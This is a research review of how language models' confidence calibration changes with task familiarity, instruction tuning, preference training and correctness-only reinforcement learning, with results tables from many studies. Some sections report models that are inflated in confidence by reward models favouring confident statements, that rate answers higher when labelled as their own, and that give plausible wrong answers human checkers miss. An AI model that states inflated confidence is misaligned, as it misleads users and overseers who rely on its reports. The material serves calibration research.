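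Difficulty is easy to see in LifeEval, since a margin of one year is obviously harder than a margin of 20. Models can misjudge difficulty more when it is hidden. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), adding an irrelevant detail to graduate economics exam problems left the right answers unchanged, but models became less accurate and rated the problems as less difficult. Models can sometimes track difficulty closely, though. In a study by Suvarna and colleagues, three models' advance forecasts fell nearly as far as their success rates on the harder set of terminal tasks.

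### Changing familiarity but not difficulty

To isolate the effect of familiarity, an experimenter needs equally hard tasks that differ in familiarity. One approach is to alter known problems, but the changes must preserve the method of solution. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) shows that some changes to a maths problem do this, while others that look just as small require harder skills.

In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) had four models write science, technology, engineering and medical problems that the models judged to be within their abilities. The researchers then replaced technical terms, translated the instructions into another European language and changed the numbers by about 15%. Each model could answer the altered problem or mark it as beyond its abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected 46% of the altered versions, Mistral Large 58%, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 79% each.

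Kale and Nadadur found that models were less willing to attempt problems that had been altered to be less familiar. They conclude that memorization had inflated the models' estimates of their own ability. But the drop in willingness doesn't suggest overconfidence on novel tasks. The study measured willingness rather than success, so the models may have been too confident about the original problems or too cautious about the altered ones. The researchers also checked only a tenth of the altered problems by hand, and some refusals may have been reasonable because the changes had made the problems incoherent.

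Memorization can inflate a model's confidence. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compared a normally trained model with one trained for so long that it memorized its training examples. The model that memorized its examples had an average token probability above 0.9 on most of its answers, well above what its accuracy justified.

Translating a question changes its language but not the knowledge it requires. Kale asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to predict their success as a percentage before answering, first on English trivia questions, then on the same questions in Marathi, an Indian language. Native speakers also wrote 201 new questions about local events, using Marathi news reports from before the models' training cutoffs.

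| Model | ECE, English trivia | ECE, same trivia in Marathi | ECE, local questions | AUROC, English trivia | AUROC, local questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 | 0.567 | 0.521 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 | 0.656 | 0.558 |

Changing the language made little difference to GPT-5.4's forecasts and a modest difference to Claude's, but both models forecast much less accurately on local questions. Kale cautions that the local questions also differed from the trivia in other ways. They were probably harder for the models, which would have raised ECE even if the forecasts had stayed the same. The fall in AUROC is better evidence that the models had trouble predicting which local questions they would answer correctly, though GPT-5.4's AUROC was not much better than chance on the English questions.

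*MSQA* (2026) has the same problem on a larger scale. It tested confidence on questions from many cultures, and most models were right only 20–50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence. This is severe overconfidence on culturally unfamiliar questions, but the questions were also hard, so unfamiliarity may not be the only cause.

Invented names allow a cleaner change in familiarity. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, with the same short question about famous, obscure and invented athletes, writers and musicians, and a similar question about cities. Before the model began to answer, simple statistics of its internal activity separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of at least 0.95 at every size. They separated famous names from real but obscure ones just as well, so the separation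 was not merely due to invented names looking made up.

A model could recognize a name and still get facts about the person wrong. For each model, a strict judge counted how many of the 42 famous athletes had all five sampled answers correct.

| Parameters | Famous athletes answered correctly every time |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 |

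The smallest model could already distinguish the famous athletes from the invented ones almost perfectly, but it could not describe any of them reliably. A forecast based only on familiarity would therefore be badly overconfident for this model and less so for larger ones. The same statistics were much worse at predicting which famous athletes a model would describe correctly.

The models seldom acted on the signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of whom were obscure or invented, they hedged once and declined to answer twice, with both refusals coming from the largest model. So these models answered overconfidently about unfamiliar names at every size, even though they had internal information about familiarity.

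Models can also be underconfident when they clearly lack the knowledge to answer. On the questions that *ConfidenceBench* classes as unknowable, models identified their answers as guesses and usually reported 25% confidence, but they were right far more often than that.

Events after a model's training cutoff offer another test, because the cutoff date has nothing to do with how hard an event is to predict. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), models forecast events from before and after their cutoffs and were told to ignore what they knew about the earlier ones. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. The models' average score worsened from 0.11 before the cutoff to 0.24 after it. GPT-5.1's score rose by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its January 2025 cutoff, so the change followed each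 model's training data rather than the date itself.

This is strong evidence that unfamiliarity makes a model's probabilities less accurate. It isn't evidence of overconfidence, since a model that lacked knowledge of new events and forecast 50% for each one would score 0.25 without being overconfident. These probabilities are also about events in the world, and they measure the model's confidence in its own answer only when it picks an outcome.

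In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured three models' overconfidence on questions about scientific advances from before and after the cutoff. On multiple-choice questions without web search, overconfidence went from 0 to −1 percentage points for GPT-5.4, from −5 to −1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 25 to 33 for DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell by about 10 points, which would account for its increase even if its confidence had not changed. On yes-or-no questions whose correct answer was "no", overconfidence fell after the cutoff for GPT-5.4 and Claude but rose for DeepSeek R1.

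If novelty alone made models overconfident, overconfidence should have risen consistently at the cutoff. This is a weak test, though, because accuracy changed little for GPT-5.4 and Claude. They may never have learned much about the earlier advances, so those may have been unfamiliar too.

Cutoff dates are not exact. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that responded that it had no knowledge of events from November 2023 onwards, but gave details of a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents that month when the prompt suggested a later cutoff. Some events treated as new to a model may therefore be in its training data, which would make any jump in the results harder to detect.

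Models also differ greatly in how often they refuse to answer when they have no information. *LLMLagBench* (2025) asked models about events from before and after their training data ended. For the later events, refusal rates ranged from 13% for Gemma 3-4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers attribute the difference to post-training.

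## Instruction tuning and preference training

Post-training, the training that follows pretraining, may explain why models differ in how often they refuse to answer. It may also explain why many base models are well calibrated while most released models are overconfident. Researchers broadly agree that post-training often makes confidence less accurate, but they have disagreed about which stage causes this.

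### What the two stages optimize

Instruction tuning may harm calibration, even though it normally uses the same log loss as pretraining, which is a proper scoring rule. The example responses are few, and developers often train on them several times. On later passes, the model can lower its loss by pushing the probability of each memorized token towards 1, even where another token would have served equally well. If this effect carries over to new requests, the model becomes overconfident. Training on a response that states a fact missing from the pretraining text may also teach the model to answer firmly when it hasn't learned the answer.

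Preference training has a different objective. To build a reward model, developers take pairs of responses to the same request and minimize

loss = −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

where R is the reward model's score for a response and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts a difference in scores into a probability. If 70% of annotators prefer response X to response Y, the loss is lowest when X scores 0.85 higher than Y. The reward model can therefore represent the split in opinion. The language model, however, earns the highest average reward by producing X every time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which limits this effect.

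In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue that this tendency, which they call preference collapse, spreads to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right.

### The disagreement over GPT-4 and LLaMA

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known result. On part of the MMLU exam questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the probabilities the model assigned to each answer letter rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. Average scores on a separate set of exams stayed about the same, so lower accuracy is unlikely to explain the increase.

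OpenAI calculated GPT-4's error of 0.074 over all four options on every question, which can make it smaller than the error for the chosen option alone. Suppose a model gives its chosen option a 95% probability and is right 80% of the time, a gap of 15 points. The other three options get about 1.7% each and are right about 6.7% of the time, a gap of 5 points. The average gap over all four is 7.5 points, half the gap for the chosen option. GPT-4 may therefore have been overconfident by about 15 points in the answers it picked.

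OpenAI compared models only at the start and end of the process. It disclosed almost nothing about the training in between and gave no result for a version with instruction tuning alone.

Zhu and colleagues measured the stages separately, using LLaMA-7B and the three tasks from their pretraining study: predicting ordinary text, predicting names in Wikipedia articles, and MMLU. They instruction-tuned the model on either Alpaca (examples generated by an OpenAI model) or conversations written by volunteers for the OpenAssistant project. They cut the datasets to the same size for the comparison and trained for three passes.

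Instruction tuning generally raised expected calibration error (ECE), and more passes over the data raised it further. The Alpaca data raised it most. On MMLU, the OpenAssistant data improved calibration during the first pass, but later passes reversed the gain. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca's examples are too alike, because a model generated them from 175 starting tasks.

Three passes of RLHF on the Alpaca-trained model then caused no significant further rise in ECE. The reward model had been trained on GPT-4's rankings of responses by GPT-4 itself and two other models.

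These results can be reconciled. GPT-4's figures cover instruction tuning and preference training together, so instruction tuning could have caused all of the loss of calibration. Zhu and colleagues also tested preference training rather gently, using LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. In their instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA had kept the deterioration from further passes very small, often around 0.001. It could easily have protected calibration during preference training too, so their finding that RLHF added little deterioration may not hold for a company that trains a large model much harder.

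### Other comparisons between stages

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version with supervised instruction tuning, and that tuned version after further training with DPO. They again measured confidence by the agreement among sampled answers. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This is nearly the reverse of the LLaMA-7B result, but it fits their theory, which predicts calibration only for models trained with a proper loss. Supervised tuning uses a proper loss, unlike DPO.

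*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same division for Qwen3-4B. Supervised training cut calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while DPO and the reinforcement learning method GRPO made confidence less reliable. The AUROC gain matters more than the drop in calibration error because it shows that supervised training also improved how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

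Supervised fine-tuning has similar effects on models that process images. In *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024), fine-tuning versions of LLaVA and Qwen-VL raised their accuracy and average confidence on questions about pictures, and calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened. The effect of instruction tuning on calibration therefore varies. Long training on a small, uniform dataset seems to harm calibration, while training on material close to the test questions can improve it.

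*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six recent models with their base versions on MMLU. It uses "instruction-tuned" to cover everything done after pretraining, so the comparison has the same limit as GPT-4's. It tested each finished model twice, once with the plain prompt used for the base model and once in the chat format, which marks the text as a user's message and an assistant's reply.

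| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, finished (chat) | ECE, base | ECE, finished (plain) | ECE, finished (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
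| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised both accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) in all six models. It added 0.131 to ECE on average, and the chat format added another 0.027. Brier scores also got worse, despite the higher accuracy. The size of these errors suggests that they cover only the chosen option, so they aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's.

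The larger model in each family lost less calibration, mostly because it made fewer errors. A model's average overconfidence can't exceed its error rate. In the chat format, ECE was a similar share of the error rate at both sizes: 54% for the smaller Llama and 53% for the larger one, 89% and 82% for Qwen, and about 100% and 96% for Gemma.

### Sharpened probabilities and temperature

Preference training can raise a model's confidence by sharpening its distribution over answers, which means moving probability from the less likely answers to the most likely one. Kadavath and colleagues found this in a quick experiment with models that Anthropic had trained by RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The models at first appeared very poorly calibrated, but a single adjustment largely fixed the problem on three evaluations.

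The adjustment is called temperature. A model first computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible token, and then converts the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Kadavath and colleagues set it to 2.5, which divides every logit by 2.5. The table shows the effect on an invented question with four options.

| Option | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Logit ÷ 2.5 | Probability at T = 2.5 |
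|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 91.3% | 2 | 61.0% |
| B | 2.5 | 7.5% | 1 | 22.5% |
| C | 0 | 0.6% | 0 | 8.3% |
| D | 0 | 0.6% | 0 | 8.3% |

At temperature T, the ratio of A's probability to B's is e^((z_A − z_B)/T). A ratio of about 12 at T = 1 falls to about 2.7 at T = 2.5, but it stays above 1 at any positive temperature as long as A has the higher logit. Temperature therefore can't change which of the two options the model ranks higher.

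Raising the temperature can change which of two questions a model is more confident about. Suppose that on the first question, answer A has a logit of 5, its only serious rival has a logit of 2.5, and the other options are negligible. A's probability falls from 92% to 73%. If A instead has a logit of 5 and three rivals at 1.2 each on the second question, its probability falls from 94% to 60%. The model is now more confident on the first question, whereas before it was more confident on the second. AUROC can therefore change, even though temperature adds no information to the logits.

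The same temperature worked on three evaluations, which suggests that this RLHF training mainly inflated the model's confidence and left much of the underlying information intact. Kadavath and colleagues caution that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that adjusting the temperature can't correct.

### Reward models that favor high confidence

Besides sharpening the probabilities of answers, preference training can change the confidence a model states, if the reward model scores confident statements higher. Leng, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024). They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a reward-model benchmark in which one response in each pair is better, and added a line stating a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

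When the two responses differed only in their confidence scores, the reward models consistently ranked the one with the high score first, whether the responses were good or bad. When the worse response had the high score and the better one had the low score, the models ranked the worse response first much more often than when neither had a score. The pattern appeared in both a separate reward model and a DPO-trained model, whose token probabilities can serve as a reward.

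Leng and colleagues then tried two corrections. Their corrected reward model receives four versions of each pair, and learns to minimize

loss = −log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

It learns to prefer high confidence on the better response and low confidence on the worse one. This requires no answer key, but the better response in a pair isn't always correct.

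The other correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during reinforcement learning:

reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the response with its confidence statement removed, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If r̄ is 1, a response that scores 2 earns 2.8 at 90% stated confidence and 1.2 at 10%. A response that scores 0 earns −0.8 at 90% and 0.8 at 10%.

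This formula is not a proper scoring rule. If a response has a 70% chance of scoring one point above average and a 30% chance of scoring one point below, the expected adjustment is 0.8(s − 0.5), which is highest when the model states 100% rather than 70%.

The table shows results for Llama3-8B answering CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, without written reasoning. Confidence was always measured after the model answered. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF.

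| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| PPO with some requests for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| The same, with the corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| PPO with the adjusted reward | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

The third row is the clearest evidence that the bias affects training. Some of that model's training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the uncorrected reward model could reward high scores. Accuracy and ECE add up to 99.7%, so the model must have stated close to 100% confidence on nearly every question. Its AUROC fell almost to chance. With the corrected reward model and the same prompts, ECE dropped by almost half at about the same accuracy.

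Ordinary PPO harmed calibration much less than Leng and colleagues suggest in their summary. Llama3-8B's ECE fell after PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons, partly because its accuracy rose. On grade-school maths with written reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26, so the model's average confidence was probably above 98% both times. The supervised model was already so overconfident that preference training could hardly make it more so.

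The corrections also improved the level of confidence more than discrimination. On CommonsenseQA, neither correction raised AUROC above the supervised model's. A DPO version of the corrected loss did better on grade-school maths, where it raised Mistral-7B's AUROC from 0.53 to 0.72 and cut its ECE from 0.42 to 0.19, with a small gain in accuracy.

### Stated confidence against token probabilities

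If preference training distorts token probabilities, a user might get better information by asking the model to state its confidence as a number. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on three sets of questions about trivia, science and common misconceptions. The confidence the models stated was typically better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, often with half the ECE.

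This is compatible with the finding that preference training inflates stated confidence. Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities in finished models, whereas Leng and colleagues compared models before and after preference training. Stated confidence could get worse during training and still be better than the token probabilities.

This advantage may not be general. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked their six pairs of models to judge each of a question's four options in turn. They measured confidence with P(True), a stated percentage, and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The finished models were worse calibrated than their base versions by all three methods. For Llama 3.1 70B in the chat format, the stated percentage had an ECE of 0.41, against 0.17 for the base model. P(True), which is a token probability, was better calibrated than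 the stated percentage in every finished model.

Tian and colleagues measured a model's confidence in the answer it had given, whereas the MMLU test measured its confidence in each of four options, three of which are always wrong. A model that states 90% for every option therefore has an ECE of 0.65. The MMLU test mainly measures whether a model will reject a wrong answer it is shown, and these models often did not.

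### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They showed each finished model a question and an answer, with the answer placed either in the assistant's reply or in the user's message, and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct.

| Method | Rise in average confidence when the answer is the assistant's | Rise in ECE |
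|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 16 points | 0.10 |
| Stated percentage | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Verbal rating | 27 points | 0.26 |

Confidence was higher for the assistant's answers in all six models and by all three methods, but the difference varied widely. Measured by stated percentage, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B and 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

The researchers put every option into the assistant's reply in turn, so the model had not necessarily chosen these answers. The effect must therefore come from the text being labelled as the assistant's, not from any memory of working out the answer. This suggests a simple remedy, which is to present the model's answer as the user's when asking afterwards how confident the model is in it. ECE and Brier scores both improved with this change. But three-quarters of the options were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in every option would have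 improved both scores. The remedy may not help a user tell good answers from bad ones.

### Restoring calibration by further training

Xiao and colleagues tried to improve the calibration of four finished models, which they had picked partly because it was poor. They trained each model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using log loss on the letter of the right answer, and tested it on 2,000 others from the same sources. They compared this training with fitting a single temperature to each model. The table gives the ECE for the chosen answer.

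| Model | ECE before repair | ECE with one temperature | ECE after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

When Xiao and colleagues averaged the errors over all four options, the Llama model's error before repair was 0.095, about half the figure in the table. This supports interpreting GPT-4's 0.074 as roughly 15 points of overconfidence.

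Further training raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the models' general responses compared about as well as before. Most of the gain in calibration carried over to a different set of science questions, although using a single temperature worked slightly better there for two of the four models. Adding an explicit penalty for miscalibration made little difference, so ordinary supervised training was enough. When the researchers also trained the models on the text of the questions, accuracy on similar questions rose by 17 to 23 points, but three of the four models then had an ECE of about 0.09 or 0.10.

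*Know When You're Wrong* likewise proposes following reinforcement learning with supervised training on the model's own outputs. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses the base model to correct the post-trained model's confidence without changing any parameters. Both approaches assume that post-training hides or distorts information about correctness but does not destroy it.

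### Fewer refusals and more errors

Whether a model answers at all is also a sign of its confidence. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) compared how often models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families gave correct, incorrect and avoidant responses on tasks that included addition, anagrams and science questions. Early models often avoided the question. Larger models with more post-training gave plausible wrong answers much more often, and people who checked the answers frequently missed errors on hard questions.

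This is a problem for users, but it is only indirect evidence about confidence, since a model may also answer more often because its threshold for answering is lower. Some avoidance by early models may also have been a failure to follow the request, since a base model can continue the text without ever reaching an answer.

### Advance forecasts

None of these researchers compared models' advance forecasts of their own success before and after instruction tuning or preference training. Leng et al. and Tian et al. studied confidence in answers already given, as did Sanz-Guerrero et al. when they asked models to judge an answer. The results for GPT-4, LLaMA-7B and the four repaired models concern the probabilities the models assigned to answers.

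In the closest test of instruction tuning's effect, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on factual answers, which made most of them worse at predicting their own success. This was supervised training on one kind of question, so it is only weak evidence about the effect of full instruction tuning.

Another reason advance forecasts may not follow the same pattern is that sharpening changes the success rate they are supposed to predict. In the four-option example, a model that picks its answer at random according to its probabilities chooses A 61% of the time before sharpening and 91% after. The right forecast therefore rises from 61% to 91% if A is correct, but falls from 22.5% to 7.5% if B is correct. If the model's forecasts stayed the same through preference training, it would become underconfident on the questions it usually gets right and overconfident on the ones it usually gets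 wrong.

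## Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers

Most reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. A program checks the answers, so a confident tone earns no extra reward from an annotator or reward model. The training still tends to make models more confident, and in several experiments it made their confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

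### One training step

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each answer:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two answers out of eight are right, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

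The reward does not depend on any confidence the model states. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that rewarding correctness does not produce calibration, which needs separate training. Stated confidence can still change, because GRPO reinforces everything in a successful answer, including any statement of confidence.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove that when right answers carry higher confidence than wrong ones, training for accuracy also raises average confidence. They conclude that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model. However, their derivation leaves out the rise in the success rate. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in its right answers to a problem and 60% in its wrong ones. Moving one percentage point of probability from wrong answers to right ones raises its success rate by 1 point but its average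 confidence by only 0.2 points, so its overconfidence on that problem shrinks. Overconfidence can grow only if the higher confidence spreads to problems that the model gets little better at solving.

### How sharpening creates overconfidence

Correctness-only training can also sharpen the probabilities of the answers themselves. Suppose a model faces questions with two options. It gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7, and that answer is right 70% of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated. During training it picks answers at random according to their probabilities, and its average reward is

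0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

If a model's preferred answer is right 70% of the time, always giving that answer earns an average reward of 0.70. The reward therefore favors moving all the probability to that answer. The model then gives it a probability of 1.0, but the answer is still right only 70% of the time, a calibration gap of 0.30.

If we add an equal number of easier questions, on which the preferred answer has a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, the model's confidence in its preferred answers separates right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.66 before sharpening. Afterwards every preferred answer has a probability of 1.0, so the AUROC falls to 0.5.

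This example assumes that training doesn't distinguish right preferred answers from wrong ones. That assumption doesn't hold on the training problems, because GRPO reinforces the less likely answer whenever the model samples it and it is right. With enough repetition, the model could learn the right answer to every training problem, and its confidence of 1.0 would be justified. What carries over to new problems may include better methods, which make more of the model's preferred answers right, but also a habit of committing to whichever answer it prefers.

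Research reviewed in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) suggests that much of the improvement from rewarding only correct answers comes from concentrating the model's probabilities. Trained models solve more problems on the first attempt, but the models they started from solve more when both get a large number of attempts. In one count on two sets of maths problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, only the trained model could solve a given problem in at most 1% of cases. Training a model only to concentrate its probabilities, without checking any answers, reproduces much of the gain.

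*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested how sharpening a model's probabilities affects calibration by varying their entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Adding a term to the training objective that favored high entropy reduced overconfidence and miscalibration, while a term that favored low entropy made both worse.

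### Confidence before and after training

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths problems, with its long reasoning mode switched off. Its mean confidence on problems from AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model had nearly the same confidence in every answer. These figures appear to come from token probabilities. The table gives averages over five sets of maths problems for both token probabilities and the confidence the model stated after answering.

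| Confidence | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated after the answer | Before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

ECE fell on both measures because accuracy rose by 11 points. Ma and colleagues argue that calibration still got worse, using "positive calibration error", which counts only the groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. For token probabilities, this error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their definition it should never exceed ECE, but ECE after training was only 0.248, so the increase is hard to interpret. The drop in AUROC is better evidence of harm. After training, the model's stated confidence was little better than chance at picking out its right answers.

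Finlay and colleagues ran a similar comparison at the AI company Cohere with a 7-billion-parameter and a 30-billion-parameter model. They first taught each model to write its reasoning and answer, followed by its confidence, in a fixed format. They then trained it on maths problems, rewarding correct answers but not accurate confidence. BigMathDigits contains maths problems like those in the training data, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

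| Test | Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | 7 billion | 76.1% → 78.9% | 0.208 → 0.211 | 0.644 → 0.502 |
| | 30 billion | 75.1% → 83.3% | 0.137 → 0.162 | 0.609 → 0.528 |
| GPQA | 7 billion | 35.7% → 38.6% | 0.419 → 0.609 | 0.584 → 0.503 |
| | 30 billion | 54.0% → 59.9% | 0.248 → 0.400 | 0.626 → 0.503 |
| TriviaQA | 7 billion | 62.9% → 64.5% | 0.276 → 0.317 | 0.763 → 0.674 |
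| | 30 billion | 52.6% → 57.4% | 0.298 → 0.418 | 0.597 → 0.509 |

On GPQA, accuracy and ECE add up to more than 99% for both trained models, and AUROC is almost exactly 0.5, as we would expect if the models stated close to 100% confidence on nearly every question. Before training, the sums were 78% and 79%, and average confidence can't have been higher than these sums. Confidence therefore rose by about 20 points or more, while accuracy rose by only 3 and 6 points. The models had trained only on maths, so the tendency to state near-certainty carried over to other subjects better than any improvement in problem solving.

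Finlay and colleagues saved a version of each model every 100 steps and reported the one with the best combination of ECE and AUROC on BigMathDigits, so an unlucky choice of version doesn't explain these results. AUROC rose only for the smaller model on SimpleQA, from 0.592 to 0.627, and that model answered just 5% of those questions correctly. The larger model didn't preserve its discrimination any better than the smaller one, but the two have different architectures, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

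### When calibration does not get worse

If a model is already almost certain of every answer, its ECE will fall as it solves more tasks, because its confidence can't rise much further. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found this in three Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that gave the final decision, on two sets of common-sense questions and two sets of requests that the model had to classify as safe or unsafe. GRPO lowered ECE in all 12 comparisons. For the smallest model on CommonsenseQA, ECE fell from 0.299 to 0.244 while accuracy rose from 67.5% to 73.7%. Most of its probabilities were close to 1 before and after training, and Yaldiz and colleagues attribute the lower ECE largely to the higher accuracy.

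The developer had already post-trained these models, which may have made them so confident at the start. Experiments that begin with a finished Qwen3 model may therefore miss harm from earlier training.

Damani and colleagues saw a similar improvement after correctness-only training of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions like those in the training data, accuracy rose from 16% to 62% and ECE fell from 0.79 to 0.38, but AUROC also fell, from 0.55 to 0.51. On other kinds of questions, accuracy rose by 3 points and ECE stayed at 0.48.

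Supervised training gave a lower expected calibration error than GRPO in all 12 of Yaldiz and colleagues' comparisons, but it also taught the models to answer without reasoning. The GRPO models reasoned first and then mostly copied their conclusion into the final token with near-certainty. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question from the original models to find out whether reinforcement learning could have done better. They concluded that GRPO had no well-calibrated responses to reinforce.

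Rewarding only correct answers does not always reduce discrimination. In *Know When You're Wrong*, GRPO barely changed the AUROC of Qwen3-4B, from 0.806 to 0.809. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on programming instead of maths, AUROC rose on all three test sets, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788. Sharpening alone would not produce this improvement, and the training may have taught the model something about which programs work.

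The effect of this training could also depend on how well calibrated the model is beforehand. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are well calibrated when they answer maths questions immediately but underconfident when they reason first. After reasoning, their most common answer is right more often than its share of the samples would suggest. Moderate sharpening might improve such a model's calibration before further sharpening made it overconfident.

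### Dividing by the standard deviation

Part of the overconfidence in some experiments comes from GRPO dividing advantages by the standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a particular gene would strongly affect cells. The model stated a probability, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome. This reward is a proper scoring rule, so it should have produced calibrated predictions. With standard GRPO, ECE was 0.292. Without this division, ECE fell to 0.036 and AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.72.

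Suppose the true probability is 0.7, and the model makes two predictions, 0.7 and 0.9. If the effect occurs, the prediction of 0.9 scores higher by 0.25. If it doesn't, 0.9 scores lower by 1.10. On average 0.9 scores lower, because 0.7 × 0.25 is less than 0.3 × 1.10. But dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size. GRPO then reinforces the prediction of 0.9, because it scores higher 70% of the time.

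This bias does not explain the Cohere results. When a wrong answer earns 0 and a right answer earns 1, the division changes how much each problem counts but not which answers GRPO reinforces. Finlay and colleagues also left the division out, and their models still became almost certain of everything.

### Confidence before reasoning

The changes in confidence described so far concern answers that a model had already produced or was producing. Forecasts made before answering could change differently, because sharpening also changes the success rate they are supposed to predict.

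Some evidence suggests that this training could remove information useful for predicting a model's own success. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) used probes to read estimates of difficulty from a model's activations during GRPO training. Probes for human-rated difficulty stayed mostly stable or improved, while probes for difficulty derived from language models became up to 50% less accurate in the early and middle layers. To predict its own success, a model probably needs to know what is hard for language models more than what is hard for people, but this experiment did not include such predictions.

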